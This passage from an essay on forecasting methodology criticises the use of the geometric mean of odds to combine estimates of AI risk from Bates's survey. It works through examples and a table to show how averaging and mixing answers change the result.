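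Critics objected that the probability of a single event is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities under each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility is. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 equally plausible futures, building a twice-human system is fairly easy and has an 80% chance of success. In the other 500 it is extremely hard and has a 0.1% chance. We should expect 400 successes in the first group and about half of one in the second, so the probability is 40%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6%. Someone who believed the 6% would accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays the buyer a dollar on success, and would lose 30 cents on average.

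The geometric mean also makes the whole probability zero if it is zero under any one of the possibilities. Under this method, anyone who admitted a small chance that machines can't think would have to be certain that nobody will ever build one that does. The method would also reduce the 8% from the two models to about five in a million.

The critics are right about this case, but the geometric mean of odds often works well for combining forecasts from people who have each considered all the evidence. Bates's survey partly fits this description, because the answers are opinions about one world. But Bates interprets the results as chances of living in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and under that interpretation the overall risk is the arithmetic mean, 9.65%.

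Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result. Imagine that one person gives 10% to each of three steps and another gives 90% to each. Their own estimates are 0.1% and 73%, with an arithmetic mean of about 36%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average for each step is 50%, and the average product is only 12.5%. Mixing assumes that someone who doubts the first step is no more likely than anyone else to doubt the second. In reality, one underlying belief about AI may be behind all of a person's answers. Bates's data show the effect of both choices:

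| What Bates multiplied | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17% | 2.3% |
| Random mixtures of answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The top left and bottom right of this table reflect the same opinions. Choosing the geometric mean changes the estimate far more than mixing the answers does.

Bates's broader advice, to look at ranges as well as single numbers, is still good. In a discussion of the essay, Bates gave the example of a house that might have been wired by an incompetent electrician. The owner may put the yearly risk of fire at 10%, but the true risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the work. The 10% figure is right for pricing a year's insurance, but the owner would do better to find out who wired the house, because the wiring needs replacing only if the incompetent electrician did it.

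The same applies to the 82%. Suppose the 0.85 for A is an average of two possibilities, an 80% chance that AI keeps improving at open-ended work, which would make A 0.95, and a 20% chance that it stops improving, which would make A 0.45. The overall estimate is 87% in the first case and 60% in the second, and the weighted average is still 82%. Replacing an input with a range doesn't change the overall estimate if the range has the same arithmetic mean and the inputs vary independently. If E and A tend to be low in the same futures, the estimate falls, for the same reason that a shared obstacle lowers it.
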